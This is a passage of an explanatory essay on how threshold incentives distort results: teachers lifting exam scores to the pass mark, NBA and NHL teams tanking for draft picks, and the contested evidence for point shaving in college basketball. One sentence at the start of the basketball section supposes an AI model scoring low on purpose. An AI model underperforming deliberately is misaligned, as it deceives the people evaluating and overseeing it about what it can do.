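The scores fit poorly with one rival explanation, that teachers were honestly correcting mistakes. The state did require teachers to rescore math and science exams between 60 and 64, but honest rescoring should lower some scores as well as raise others, and the corrected scores should be spread across the scale. In math and science, nearly all the surplus was at exactly 55 and 65. The English exams provide a clearer test. Adding one essay point to a 60 makes it a 64, so honest corrections would have partly refilled the gap at 64, but the gap was, if anything, deepest there.

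Two comparisons help rule out quirks of the exams as the cause of the jumps in scores. The city's math and English tests for grades 3 to 8 also had important cutoffs, but state graders scored them instead of local teachers, and the scores showed no jumps at those cutoffs. The June 2001 chemistry exam had only multiple-choice questions, so teachers had no essays to judge generously. Its scores still jumped visibly at 55 and 65, though much less than on similar exams. These jumps are hard to explain as lenient judgment, which suggests that some teachers were willing to change or fill in answers.

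Teachers at almost every school raised some near misses. They raised about 24% of them at the school at the 10th percentile and 56% at the 90th, and no sizable group of schools was near zero. Schools' demographics explained almost none of this variation.

Which teachers graded the exams seems to have mattered more. Schools that raised many scores in U.S. history also did so in global history (a correlation of 0.78), and the same social studies teachers probably graded both. For most other pairs of subjects, the correlation was about 0.3 or lower. A department's grading habits also persisted from 2004–2006 to 2007–2009 if its teachers stayed, but hardly at all if they had all been replaced.

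Teachers raised scores on 6.6% of all exams by Black and Hispanic students and 3.6% of those by white and Asian students, because Black and Hispanic students were more likely to score near a cutoff. Near a cutoff, teachers raised 43.2% of Black and Hispanic students' scores and 46.7% of white and Asian students' scores. Students with a disciplinary record or more than 20 absences were also less likely to get the extra points, even compared with others at the same school. Teachers were apparently using what they knew about a student to decide whom to help.

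### When other people did the grading

In February 2011, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of statewide scores. Its reporters had obtained the scores through a freedom of information request and shared them with the economists. That May, the state ordered schools to stop rescoring exams just below the cutoffs. In October it announced that, from January 2013, teachers could no longer score their own students' state exams. The city tried out central grading in June 2012, when teachers from other schools graded various core exams for 164 of its 330 high schools with Regents exams. The rest still graded their own.

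The table shows the share of scores near the 65 cutoff that graders raised, with standard errors in parentheses.

| June exams | Rules in force | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Rescoring, local grading | 73.2% (1.0) | 62.4% (0.5) |
| 2011 | No rescoring, local grading | 17.2% (0.5) | 13.0% (0.3) |
| 2012 | No rescoring, central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4% (0.3) | 12.3% (0.3) |
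| 2013 | No rescoring, central grading everywhere | 0.6% (0.3) | 1.4% (0.2) |

The large drop in 2011 may be due to the ban on rescoring. But the ban came three months after the newspaper story, so teachers may instead have become more careful because the public was watching.

The 2012 results are cleaner because both groups of schools were exposed to the same newspaper coverage and had to follow the same ban. The share fell by 17 points in the schools that sent their exams elsewhere and by less than one point in those that didn't. City officials said they had not selected particular schools for the pilot, and the two groups had similar test scores beforehand.

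This matters because under most innocent explanations, the pile at 65 would have stayed. Students still needed 65 to graduate, so they had as much reason to study as before. If the conversion charts or the true shape of the distribution had caused the pile, it would have remained no matter who graded the exams. The sumo evidence lacks as good a comparison because the 2011 scandal affected all wrestlers at once.

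The pilot doesn't show what central grading would have done on its own, since no school combined it with rescoring. The 2013 estimate of 1.4% is several standard errors above zero, although Dee and colleagues describe the manipulation as completely eliminated. Those standard errors reflect only the scatter of the counts around the curve, so a slightly wrong curve could account for the 1.4%.

### Why teachers did it

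If teachers were protecting their schools or their pay, they should have raised more scores when more depended on them. Dee and colleagues tested this with four comparisons of the share of near-miss scores that teachers raised.

| Comparison | More pressure or pay | Less pressure or pay |
|---|---|---|
| After and before the federal and city systems for rating schools | 42.4% | 60.0% |
| Schools that missed or met federal targets the year before | 44.1% | 43.8% |
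| Schools that the city graded D or F, or A or B, the year before | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Schools with or without staff bonuses for results | 41.3% | 44.2% |

The bonus comparison is the most informative because it comes from a randomized experiment. Schools in the program could receive up to $3,000 per union member, based partly on Regents pass rates, but their teachers raised no more scores than teachers at other schools. The before-and-after comparison is weaker because much else changed in those years, but it shows that teachers were already raising scores before the rating systems existed.

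Teachers also raised about 37% of the scores just below 65 on elective exams in chemistry, physics and advanced math. Students take these exams for a better diploma, so helping them finish high school wasn't the teachers' only motive.

The paper concludes, largely by ruling out other explanations, that teachers probably wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing, and that doing so had become a cultural norm. Its data don't identify individual graders, and a teacher might also have wanted to avoid an argument with a parent or having the same student in class again next year. Still, the wish to spare students is a better explanation than money or school ratings, and it fits the graders' preference for well-behaved students.

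In their 2011 draft, Dee, Jacob and McCrary declined to call the pattern definitive evidence of cheating, because they couldn't tell whether teachers knew what they were doing. Someone who rereads an essay looking for one more point may sincerely find one. The later paper says that teachers acted "purposefully". The spikes at exactly 55 and 65 support this, at least for many of the scores, because a grader with only a vague wish to be kind would often give more points than the student needed.

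The teachers deviated deliberately, even though they did it out of kindness. They were grading for the state, which wanted a 64 to count as a fail, and they changed results because of where the pass mark was. A selfish motive would have produced the same cluster of scores at 65. An investigator who considers only the rewards to the person recording the result could miss the relevant incentive jump, because the most important reward here went to the student.

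### What the extra points did for students

Nobody can identify the students whose scores teachers raised, so Dee and colleagues used the reforms to estimate the effects. They compared students who scored in the suspicious range before and after 2011, using higher-scoring students to account for other changes over time. After the reforms, students in the range were 27.2 percentage points less likely to pass on their first attempt and 4.6 points less likely to graduate within four years. If the drop in passing caused the drop in graduation, each raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points (4.6/27.2). In an August 2017 draft of the paper, Dee and colleagues estimated the increase at 22 points.

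Having a score raised also made a student about 10 percentage points less likely to take the courses for the Advanced Regents Diploma. The standard error is 5 percentage points, so this result is much less certain than the one for graduation. The effect is probably because students who failed had to study the material again, and some then knew it well enough to continue.

For most students near the line, the extra points did not change either outcome. The paper estimates that about half of those who failed because of the reforms retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary Regents diploma, and another 23% would not have graduated in any case. About 17% lost a diploma that a raised score would have given them, and about 10% took advanced courses they would otherwise have skipped. Across the city, raised scores produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year.

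## Basketball teams that gain by losing

A basketball team can gain by making its own results worse, unlike the Chicago and New York teachers, who raised scores. Quetelet's conscripts did the same when they passed for shorter men, and an AI model might do so by scoring low on purpose. The National Basketball Association (NBA), North America's top professional league, gives its weakest teams the best chance of hiring the most promising new players. Late in a bad season, a loss can therefore be worth more than a win. Fans call losing for this reason "tanking".

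### What a loss is worth

The NBA has 30 teams, and each plays 82 regular-season games. Sixteen teams go on to the playoffs, which bring extra home games and ticket money. Before the next season, the teams take turns choosing players who are new to the league in a draft, and teams that missed the playoffs choose first. Once a team can no longer reach the playoffs, another win brings it very little, but a worse record may bring an earlier pick.

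An early pick is valuable because only five players from each team are on the court at once. Soebbing (2011), in *The Amateur Draft, Competitive Balance, and Tanking in the National Basketball Association*, summarizes estimates he published a year earlier with Price and two other economists. First picks from 1977 to 2008 produced about 45 wins for their teams over five years. The first pick raised a team's ticket revenue by $4.5 million and the second pick by $2.25 million. A team would have to lose more than 20 extra games before the drop in ticket sales cancelled out the gain from the first pick. Since 1995 the league has fixed the pay of first-round picks for their first few years, so a future star is cheap.

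In sumo, the reward jumps at the eighth win. Basketball has no such threshold, but the main reason to win disappears at a known moment, different for each team, while the reason to lose remains. If teams tank, their results should get worse after that moment, but only in years when losing improves the draft pick.

### Six sets of draft rules

The NBA has changed the reward for losing several times.

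| Drafts | How the league awarded the first pick | Chance for the team with the worst record |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 to 1984 | Coin flip between the worst team in each conference | 50% |
| 1985 and 1986 | Equal lottery among teams that missed the playoffs | One in seven (1985) |
| 1987 to 1989 | Equal lottery, but only for the first three picks | Same as the other teams in the lottery |
| 1990 to 1993 | Lottery weighted toward the worst teams | 16.7% (1990) |
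| 1994 to 2018 | More steeply weighted lottery | 25% |
| 2019 to 2026 | Flatter lottery | 14%, the same as the next two teams |

Under all of these rules except the lottery of 1985 and 1986, teams that didn't win a top pick chose in reverse order of their records.

The league introduced the equal lottery because owners and officials suspected that several teams, above all the Houston Rockets, had lost on purpose in 1983–84 to get a college star, Akeem Olajuwon. It removed the reward for losing but also stopped helping the weakest teams. Golden State had the worst record in 1984–85 and received the seventh pick. After more complaints, the league gave teams with worse records better odds. In the 1990 draft, the team ranked *r* from the bottom had a (12 − *r*)/66 chance of the first pick, so each place down the standings added about 1.5 percentage points. After the Orlando Magic won the 1993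 lottery with a 1.5% chance, the league shifted the odds further toward the worst teams.

These changes are useful because they altered the reward for losing while leaving most other things about a bad season unchanged. In 1985, eliminated teams still had tired players, injuries and disappointed fans, but they couldn't improve their draft position by losing.

### Three seasons compared

Taylor and Trogdon (2002), in *Losing to win*, used every regular-season game from three seasons under three different rules: 1983–84 (coin flip), 1984–85 (equal lottery) and 1989–90 (weighted lottery). They predicted the result of each game with a logit model, a regression for outcomes that are either yes or no:

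ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁Home + *b*₂Neutral + *b*₃Winpct + *b*₄OppWinpct + *b*₅Clinch + *b*₆OppClinch + *b*₇Elim + *b*₈OppElim

Here *p* is the team's probability of winning, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is its odds of winning. Home and Neutral record where the teams played. The two Winpct variables are the shares of games that the team and its opponent had won so far that season, a proxy for their quality. Clinch is 1 for a team that has secured a playoff place, and Elim is 1 for a team that can no longer secure one. The model therefore compares eliminated teams with others that have similar records and play similar opponents in the same kind of venue.

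| Season | Reward for losing | Odds of losing after elimination | Eliminated team's chance of winning | Its opponent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Yes | About 2.5 times as high | −22 points | +23.7 points |
| 1984–85 | No | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 1989–90 | Yes | About 2.2 times as high | −19 points | +25 points |

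Baylor University's announcement of the findings, *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'*, says eliminated teams in 1983–84 were "approximately two-and-a-half times more likely to lose". The figure must refer to odds, because a team that already loses 60% of its games can't lose two and a half times as many. If a team has an even chance of winning, multiplying its odds of losing by 2.5 reduces that chance from 50% to 29%. This drop agrees with the 22 "percent" that Soebbing reports, which must therefore mean percentage points.

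The 1984–85 season is the placebo, because losing brought no reward that year. If a team's record overstated how good it was by April because its best player was hurt in February, losses caused by the injury would be counted as an effect of elimination. But the same error would occur in all three seasons, and the effect appears only in the two that rewarded losing.

This evidence still covers only one season without a reward for losing, and only seven teams missed the playoffs that year. The league had also changed its rules straight after an unusually suspicious season, so the next one might have looked better even without the change.

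One season can show only a little. In a replication for the undergraduate thesis *Why Losing is Winning in the National Basketball Association* (2003), Lin ran a similar model on 2001–02 and found that eliminated teams' odds of losing were 1.5 times as high. The season included only about 117 appearances by eliminated teams. The regression also counts every game twice, once from each side, which makes the standard errors too small, as Lin acknowledges. Correcting for this by multiplying them by √2 leaves the estimate only 1.2 standard errors from zero. The estimate for 1984–85 is probably no more precise, because only seven teams were eliminated that season, compared with 13 in 2001–02. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with a 50% increase in the odds of losing, though probably not with one as large as in 1983–84.

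### More seasons, and a disagreement

In 2010, Price, Soebbing and their coauthors studied about 30 seasons, beginning in 1977–78. They found that eliminated teams tanked under both weighted lotteries but not under the equal lottery, which supports Taylor and Trogdon. The pattern became more persistent after 1995, when fixed salaries for new players made early picks more valuable.

But the two studies disagree about the coin-flip years. Price and colleagues found only very weak evidence of tanking from 1977 to 1984, and none in 1983–84, the season whose supposed scandal led to the first lottery. They argue that this is because at most a handful of teams could still finish last in their conference and qualify for the coin flip. That is reasonable for the first pick, but every other eliminated team could also move up the draft order by losing.

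The statistical methods differ too. Price and colleagues included a constant for each team, which accounts for lasting differences between teams that the win percentage misses. That makes their estimate somewhat more credible, so the 1983–84 result is weak evidence by itself. The contrast between the equal lottery and the weighted ones is better supported, because both studies found it.

Both studies also miss any tanking that starts before elimination. If a team tries to lose from the first game in October, its low win percentage makes it look like a bad team, and the model predicts that it will keep losing. The Philadelphia 76ers did roughly this from 2013. Under a new general manager, Sam Hinkie, they took apart their roster and won 19, 18 and 10 games in three seasons. They then had a top-three draft pick four years in a row.

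### Injuries, young players and low morale

Eliminated teams have honest reasons to lose more often. Evan Wasch, the NBA's head of basketball strategy, told The Ringer, a sports site, in March 2025 that such teams may want to protect a veteran with an injury or find out how good their young players are. The players may also be discouraged.

These honest reasons for losing should apply under any draft rule, so they don't explain why the effect of elimination would vanish under the equal lottery. They could still account for some of the losing in other years. They can also combine with the reward for losing. A team might play a star with a sore knee in November but rest him with the same injury in March because it now gains by losing.

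Ice hockey has a similar draft and much better records of who played. Fornwagner (2017), in *Incentives to lose revisited*, studied 23,226 National Hockey League games from 26 seasons between 1988 and 2016. Teams that missed the playoffs lost 58.6% of their games before elimination and 64.2% afterward. Bad luck doesn't explain the increase, because elimination tends to follow a run of losses, and a team that had only been unlucky should have done better afterward. With controls similar to Taylor and Trogdon's, elimination significantly lowered a team's chance of winning in 17 of the 26 seasons, by 9 to 26 percentage points.

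But the effect doesn't follow the hockey league's draft rules very closely. It was largest in 2015, just after the league had cut the worst team's chance in the lottery from 25% to 20%. The chance was still 20% in 2016, but the effect was close to zero. Fornwagner suggests that the new players in 2016 may have been less attractive, and that a new lottery for the second and third picks made the reward for finishing last less certain. Either is possible, but estimates for single seasons also vary a lot by chance. Hockey also had no season like the NBA's 1984–85, when losing brought no reward.

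Economists found no evidence of tanking in Australian football, where teams are larger and young players' prospects are harder to judge. Soebbing cites this as a sign that the value of a single new player affects whether teams tank.

### Who does the losing

A team's manager can tank by leaving the good players on the bench, so no one has to play badly, as a player does when he shaves points for gamblers.

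Players have little reason to help their team lose. Their next contract depends on how well they play, and the new star may take someone's job. Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, installment #1637* (2026) quotes a study of very long shots, or "heaves", taken just before a quarter ends. A heave can only help the team, but it will probably miss, and the miss used to count against the player's record. Players took 58% of these chances before the NBA stopped counting the misses against them in 2025–26, and 94% afterward. Before the change, accurate shooters and players in the last year of a contract were especially reluctant to shoot. Since players passed up shots that could help their team in order to protect their statistics, they seem unlikely to miss on purpose to make it lose.

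The hockey data include each player's time on the ice, so Fornwagner could check whether coaches used weaker lineups after elimination. Fornwagner measured a player's quality by his average plus-minus score before elimination, which is the goals his team scored while he was playing minus those it conceded, excluding goals scored with a one-man advantage. Before elimination, better players got more ice time. Afterward they got slightly less than weaker ones, and the difference is about 17 standard errors.

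The change is small. The published coefficients imply that a player one standard deviation better than average played about 21 seconds more per game than an average player before elimination and 3 seconds less after it, out of roughly 17 minutes. Part of this change may have come from players' form. The quality score is based on the same games as the earlier playing time, so it includes short runs of good form that coaches may have rewarded with extra minutes. As form changed, the link between quality and playing time would have weakened even if no team planned to lose. Coaches also made about 1% fewer substitutions after elimination.

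Fornwagner calls this a concrete losing strategy but acknowledges that the data can't distinguish it from injuries or from giving young players experience. The data do show that part of the decline came from decisions about who played, and low player morale wouldn't explain those decisions.

Spectators can see a weaker lineup, and it usually breaks no rule, but the team can hide its reason for using it. Highley, Duncan and Volkov (2026), in *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation*, reject punishing teams for tanking because nobody can reliably prove intent. In the terms used for the salespeople, the league is the principal and wants every team to try to win, so a team that rests healthy players for a draft pick is deviating deliberately even if the rules allow it.

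Some teams have already traded away their next first-round pick, and these would make a good placebo group. They face the same injuries and disappointment after elimination, but another team benefits from their losses. If they keep winning at their usual rate while teams that own their picks decline, the draft is the likely cause of the decline. In January 2026, The Ringer counted three such teams among the 11 worst in the league. Three teams are too few for a reliable comparison, but researchers could pool many seasons. A team that trades away its pick is also probably trying harder to win in the first place, which could bias the comparison.

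### The Utah fine and the 2025–26 season

In March 2025, the NBA fined the Utah Jazz $100,000 for repeatedly resting Lauri Markkanen, their best forward. The Jazz were competing for the worst record in the league. By then the three worst teams had equal chances of the first pick, but the worst record still had some value. The team with that record couldn't pick later than fifth, while the second-worst could fall to sixth and the third-worst to seventh. The fine was about 2% of the ticket revenue that Price and colleagues attributed to a first pick, so it can't have been much of a deterrent.

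Trades create sharper jumps in incentives. A team may trade away a draft pick with "protection", which lets it keep the pick if it lands early in the draft. In 2025 the 76ers owed their pick to Oklahoma City unless it was among the first six, so slipping from sixth to seventh meant losing it. The 76ers stopped playing two injured stars and lost most of their games in March. Two years earlier, the league had fined the Dallas Mavericks $750,000 for trying to lose games to keep a pick that was protected in the top ten.

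League officials told The Ringer that the 2019 lottery and the play-in tournament, a set of extra games for the last playoff places, had kept more teams competing. An average of 23.6 teams were still in contention with 15 games left, compared with 19.6 before. But the play-in increased the number of available places from 16 to 20, which would add about four teams even if no team tried harder.

It was also hard to tell who was tanking. Halfway through the 2025–26 season, The Ringer reviewed the 11 worst teams. Three didn't own their draft picks, Indiana had lost its star to a torn Achilles tendon, Sacramento had paid too much for veterans, and three others had suffered from bad luck or bad decisions. Only Brooklyn, Washington and Utah seemed to have planned to lose, and all three had recently been winning surprisingly often. Later in the season, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The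 NBA thinks it solved its tanking problem* (2026), Utah and Washington frequently took their best players off mid-game. That is harder to explain as rest than leaving a player out for the night, though a coach can still say he wanted to see the younger players.

### Moving the jump

On May 28, 2026, the NBA's board of governors voted for a new lottery, known as "3-2-1" after the number of balls each team gets. The chances below are calculated from the total of 37 balls.

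| Teams | Balls each | Chance of the first pick |
|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 2 | 5.4% |
| Next seven | 3 | 8.1% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference (four teams) | 2 | 5.4% |
| Losers of the two play-in games between seventh and eighth place | 1 | 2.7% |

Teams at the bottom of the table now have an incentive to win, because climbing out of the last three places raises a team's chance of the first pick by half. Within the group of seven, another loss doesn't change that chance.

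Highley, a computer scientist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the format will end tanking but do little for really bad teams. He may be too optimistic about tanking, because a team that just misses the play-in has an 8.1% chance of the first pick, while one that just reaches it has 5.4%. Most teams would probably still prefer a chance at the playoffs, but a weak team might prefer the better draft odds in a year with an exceptional new player.

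The new lottery is another test of the theory. If teams have been losing to get better draft picks, the worst ones should lose less often after elimination than they used to. If they have been losing because of injuries, young players and low morale, their results should change little.

Other proposals move the jump to a different date. The league considered fixing the lottery odds by the standings on March 1, so that later losses would not help a team. Under such plans, teams know the date in advance, as *Reducing the Incentive to Tank* (2026) points out, so they can lose deliberately before it.

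Highley and colleagues instead propose a carry-over lottery, in which every team that misses the playoffs receives 1,000 tickets, however many games it lost, and keeps unused tickets for later years. A team that wins the first pick gives up all its tickets, and the winners of the next three picks give up 75%, 50% and 25%. Teams also lose tickets for succeeding in the playoffs, from a quarter for losing in the second round to all of them for winning the championship.

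Suppose the teams in the lottery hold 25,000 tickets in total. A team that has missed the playoffs three years running without winning a top pick has 3,000 tickets and a 12% chance of the first pick. A team that has just missed them for the first time, with no tickets saved up, has 1,000 tickets and a 4% chance. Neither can improve its chance by losing in April, because its own number of tickets is already fixed. Weak teams still get help, but it is based on several years of failure instead of one. This gets around Munro and Banchio's proof that no draft based only on final records can both reward bad teams and remove the incentive to lose.

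The remaining jump is at the edge of the playoffs, where a team that narrowly misses gets 1,000 tickets and a place in the lottery. The proposal assumes that teams would rather be in the playoffs. In some years a new player might be so good that teams would prefer the lottery, so Highley and colleagues would survey journalists beforehand and, if necessary, let some playoff teams into the lottery too. They also assume that no team has traded a protected pick. A team that had, like the 76ers in 2025, would still have a reason to lose.

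## College basketball and the disputed finding of point shaving

Unlike a team that gives up wins for a better draft pick, a basketball player who shaves points for gamblers doesn't have to lose. His team can still win, as long as it wins by less than the bookmakers expected. In 2006 the economist Justin Wolfers estimated that players had done this in about 6% of American college games with a strong favorite. Other economists then found the same pattern of scores in games that hardly anyone had a reason to fix, and most of those who replied to Wolfers concluded that he was wrong about how scores would be distributed without point shaving.

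### Winning the game and losing the bet

Bookmakers take bets on the margin of victory as well as on the winner. They set a point spread, roughly the margin by which they expect the stronger team to win. A bet on the favorite pays only if the favorite wins by more than the spread, which bettors call covering the spread. A bet on the underdog pays if the underdog wins the game or loses by less than the spread. A bettor typically risks $11 to win $10.

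Suppose the spread is 14 points and a gambler bets $110,000 on the underdog.

| Final margin | Favorite's result | Gambler's result |
|---|---|---|
| Favorite by 17 | Wins and covers | Loses $110,000 |
| Favorite by 14 | Wins, exactly on the spread | Gets his stake back |
| Favorite by 11 | Wins but doesn't cover | Wins $100,000 |
| Underdog by 1 | Loses | Wins $100,000 |

If the favorite is heading for a 17-point win, one of its players can cut the margin to 11 by missing two easy shots and letting an opponent score once. His team still wins, and few spectators will notice. A gambler who bets $110,000 to win $100,000 loses $5,000 on average if he has an even chance of winning. If a bribe raises his chance to 90%, he makes $79,000 on average before paying the player.

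The gambler's incentive jumps at a winning margin of 14 points, while the team's jumps at zero. Any margin from 1 to 13 satisfies both, so Wolfers looked for more games than expected in that range.

### From a gap to a rate

In *Point Shaving*, Wolfers (2006) studied 44,120 games played between 1989 and 2005 in Division I, the top level of the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA). He called a team a strong favorite if the spread was at least 12 points. His test compares two equally wide ranges of winning margins, one on each side of the spread. For a spread of 14, these are wins by 1 to 13 points and wins by 15 to 27.

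According to Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar (2016), in *Is Point Shaving in College Basketball Widespread?*, Wolfers found 46.2% of strong favorites in the lower range and 40.7% in the upper one. To turn this gap into a rate of bribery, let *r* be the share of strong favorites with a bribed player. About half of those teams would have failed to cover anyway, so the bribe changes the result in only *r*/2 of the games. If honest play would put the same share *p* in each range, then

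*p* + *r*/2 = 46.2% and *p* − *r*/2 = 40.7%, so *r* = 5.5%.

Wolfers rounded the share of changed results to 3% and doubled it to get 6%. According to Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006), that amounts to about 500 games in 16 seasons, or 1.1% of all games in the sample.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. If 500 games are 6% of the total, there were about 8,300 games with a strong favorite, so the standard error of the gap is about 1 percentage point.

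The same data give a lower rate if we assume only that honest strong favorites cover half the time. According to Sports Illustrated, strong favorites covered 48.37% of the time, compared with 50.01% for all favorites. If bribery explains the whole 1.63-point shortfall from 50%, and half of the bribed teams would have failed to cover anyway, the bribed share is about 3.3%. The estimate depends heavily on what we assume about honest games.

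Sports Illustrated also cites a 2003 NCAA survey in which 1.5% of Division I players said a teammate had taken money from gamblers to play poorly. This suggests that point shaving existed but doesn't show how common it was, because a dozen teammates could have reported the same player.

### Testing the symmetry assumption

The calculation assumes that, without bribery, a strong favorite is as likely to beat the spread by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Wolfers called this assumption a "simple shortcut," and his critics mostly tested it. He described his result as prima facie evidence, meaning that it would stand only until someone found a better explanation.

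One way to test the point-shaving explanation is to look for the same pattern where bribery is unlikely. Borghesi found it in professional basketball and football, as *A case study in sports law analytics* recounts in a review of the dispute. He argued that highly paid professionals were unlikely to risk their careers for a bribe. This is suggestive, but some professionals do cheat. Jontay Porter, who earned about $400,000 a year in the NBA, admitted leaving games early in 2024 so that gamblers could win bets on his performance. Schmidt and Stuck found no asymmetry in college football, and suggested that one football player has too little influence on the score to be worth bribing.

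Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, used a better placebo group, college games for which Las Vegas bookmakers offered no spread. Gamblers had little reason to bribe anyone in these games because they could at most place small bets with a local bookmaker. Bernhardt and Heston estimated the missing spreads from published ratings of team strength and found patterns in the scores very similar to those in games with a spread. Estimated spreads are less accurate than real ones, which could distort the comparison. But to explain the similarity, the errors would have to produce the same pattern as bribery in games where bribery hardly paid.

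Another test used the movement of spreads before each game. A gambler who has bribed a favorite's player bets on the underdog, and if he bets enough, bookmakers lower the spread. Rigged games should therefore be more common when the spread falls. The University of Maryland's *Past Study on Point Shaving Gives Context to FBI Gambling Probe* (2025) reports that the anomaly was equally large whether the spread rose or fell. This test is less convincing than the one with no betting lines, because a careful gambler would keep his bets too small to move the spread.

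Paul and Weinbach ran a similar check on the number of bets placed on each side and found nothing unusual in games with large favorites. Diemer objected that they had counted bets rather than dollars. A few people who know about a fix may place a few very large bets, which a count would miss.

### Overtime and half a point

Overtime accounts for part of the gap. Basketball games can't end in a tie, and a strong favorite that has to play overtime usually wins by a few points, which is in the range that Wolfers found suspicious.

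Berkowitz and colleagues measured this effect in 21,190 games from the 2007–08 to 2012–13 seasons. Strong favorites won without covering the spread in 44.79% of their games and won by a margin in the matching range above the spread in 39.31%. The gap of 5.48 percentage points is almost identical to the one Wolfers found. Excluding overtime games reduced it to 4.06 percentage points.

Bookmakers may also set spreads slightly too high. In *Totals Markets as Evidence Against Widespread Point Shaving*, Borghesi, Paul and Weinbach (2010) looked at bets on the two teams' combined score. Gamblers prefer to bet on high scores, so bookmakers raise the line, and results fall just under it more often than just over. Gamblers also like to bet on favorites, so bookmakers have a reason to raise point spreads too.

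Even a very small error in the spread would change the result. When Berkowitz and colleagues lowered every spread by half a point, the smallest possible step, the gap for strong favorites shrank from 5.48 percentage points to 2.28. They still call this gap statistically significant, but their formula treats the two shares as if they came from separate samples, when both come from the same games. Correcting for this gives a standard error of about 1.35 percentage points, which puts the remaining gap only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

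Berkowitz and colleagues think half a point is too large a correction because it makes favorites as a whole cover too often. It may be about right for strong favorites, whose median result was half a point below the spread. But bribery would also lower the median, so this adjustment can't distinguish a spread set too high from a player paid to miss.

### Why a team with a big lead stops adding to it

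Gregory (2017) gives the most complete innocent explanation in *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?*. Gregory modeled teams that care only about winning and asked what margins they would produce.

In the model, the team with the ball gets a chance to shoot every second and has 35 seconds to take one. Each chance has some probability of success and is worth two or three points. The team shoots if the expected points from that chance are greater than

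*R* = (expected points from waiting) + *φ* × (expected extra seconds from waiting).

Here *φ* is the value of a second, measured in points. It is close to zero early in the game. Late in the game it is positive for the leading team, which benefits from running down the clock, and negative for the trailing team. The leading team therefore turns down shots it would have taken earlier, while the trailing team accepts worse ones. The trailing team may also foul on purpose, which gives the opponent free throws but stops it from using up time.

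Stalling reduces the leader's expected margin of victory. In games with a spread of about 16 to 20, favorites averaged 0.93 points per possession and underdogs 0.72, and one possession for each team took about 31 seconds together. At that pace, each team gets about 19 possessions in the last ten minutes, and the favorite's lead grows by 4 points. If a favorite that is already far ahead holds the ball for 25 seconds each time and scores only 0.85 points per possession, each team gets between 14 and 15 possessions, and the lead grows by about 2 points. The favorite wins by 2 points less, but the underdog has four or five fewer chances to catch up.

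Stalling explains the smaller leads, but the asymmetry also has another cause. Gregory's estimates imply that slowing down hurts a team less than hurrying does, so the leading team changes its play more than the trailing team, and the lead tends to shrink. The effect levels off because there is a limit to how much a team can stall. The hypothetical games below have a point spread of 16.

| Margin if both teams played normally | Change from late tactics | Final margin | Favorite's result |
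|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +5 | 3 | Wins but doesn't cover |
| 7 | +2 | 9 | Wins but doesn't cover |
| 16 | 0 | 16 | Exactly on the spread |
| 25 | −1 | 24 | Wins and covers |
| 34 | −1 | 33 | Wins by more than twice the spread |

With normal play, the margins are symmetrical around 16, and one game falls in each of Wolfers's two ranges. With late tactics, two games fall in the lower range and only one in the upper, because the weaker results bunch together between zero and the spread while the biggest win remains very large. Wolfers's test would indicate point shaving even though nobody took a bribe.

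Gregory estimated the model from 320,064 first-half possessions in 5,258 games played between 2003 and 2008. Using only first halves was sensible, because a bribed player would probably underperform mostly later in the game, and including second halves would have made his deliberate misses part of the model of honest play. Gregory started the simulated second halves from a symmetrical distribution of halftime leads, so that any asymmetry in the results had to come from the tactics.

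When the simulated teams tried to score as many points as possible, their margins were nearly symmetrical. When they played to win and the trailing team could foul, the simulation closely matched real results. These games involved no point shaving, but Wolfers's test indicated it in about 7% of those with a spread above 16. Real teams behave much as the model predicts. In the last five minutes, favorites took over two seconds longer per possession when their lead was 10 points larger, and quick fouls were about four times as common in situations where they are the best strategy in the model.

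Gregory's result shows that honest play can produce an asymmetry as large as the one Wolfers found. It is weaker evidence of how much of the real asymmetry comes from honest play. Only 13% of Gregory's games, about 680, had a spread above 16 points, so the gap measured in those real games has a standard error of around 3.5 percentage points. The simulated and real figures could therefore be statistically indistinguishable even if players had shaved points in several percent of the real games.

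### A second estimate of honest play

Berkowitz and colleagues replaced the symmetry assumption with odds from the money line, a bet on which team wins, regardless of the margin. These odds imply a probability of winning. When Charlotte played Fordham in January 2008, the odds, adjusted for the bookmaker's profit, implied that Charlotte had a 73.1% chance of winning. If Charlotte had a 50% chance of covering the 7.5-point spread, it had a 23.1% chance of winning without covering.

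Averaged over all strong favorites, this method predicts that 41.96% should win without covering the spread. Correcting for the tendency of such odds to underrate favorites raises the prediction to 43.19%. The actual share was 44.79%, so Berkowitz and colleagues conclude that the corrected odds reduce the discrepancy by more than two-thirds, from 5.48 points to 1.60.

That comparison overstates the improvement. The 5.48 points are the gap between two ranges, so each game that moves from one to the other counts twice, as missing from the first and as surplus in the second. The 1.60 points count it only once, so the comparable starting figure is 2.74 and the reduction is about 40%. By Wolfers's reasoning, a surplus of 1.60 points would still mean bribery in 3.2% of strong favorites' games. The uncorrected odds predict 41.96%, almost exactly the 42.05% that symmetry implies, so they don't support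 the critics at all.

Berkowitz and colleagues also used bets on the second half, which bookmakers offer at halftime. Bookmakers know the score by then and can allow for stalling, but they presumably don't know about a bribe. Among strong favorites that led at halftime without yet having covered, the new spreads implied that 50.9% would win without covering, and 50.1% did. This fits the innocent explanation, although the comparison is between a single forecast for each game and results that vary widely around those forecasts. Berkowitz and colleagues also looked for teams that repeatedly won without covering, as a team with a corrupt player might, and found no evidence of point shaving.

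### Evidence on the other side

Diemer and Leeds (2013), in *Failing to Cover*, came closer to supporting Wolfers. They found that results had two peaks, one on each side of where honest games should center, and read this as a sign that some favorites win by too little and some underdogs lose by too much. They did not find the anomaly in the NCAA's postseason tournament, where players have more reason to win and more people are watching.

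The tournament result counts against the innocent explanation, because teams stall to protect a lead in the tournament too. But the sample is small. Sixteen tournaments at the present size of 68 teams would have just over 1,000 games. If a fifth of them had a strong favorite, the standard error of the gap would be about 6 percentage points, so an anomaly as large as Wolfers's could easily disappear by chance.

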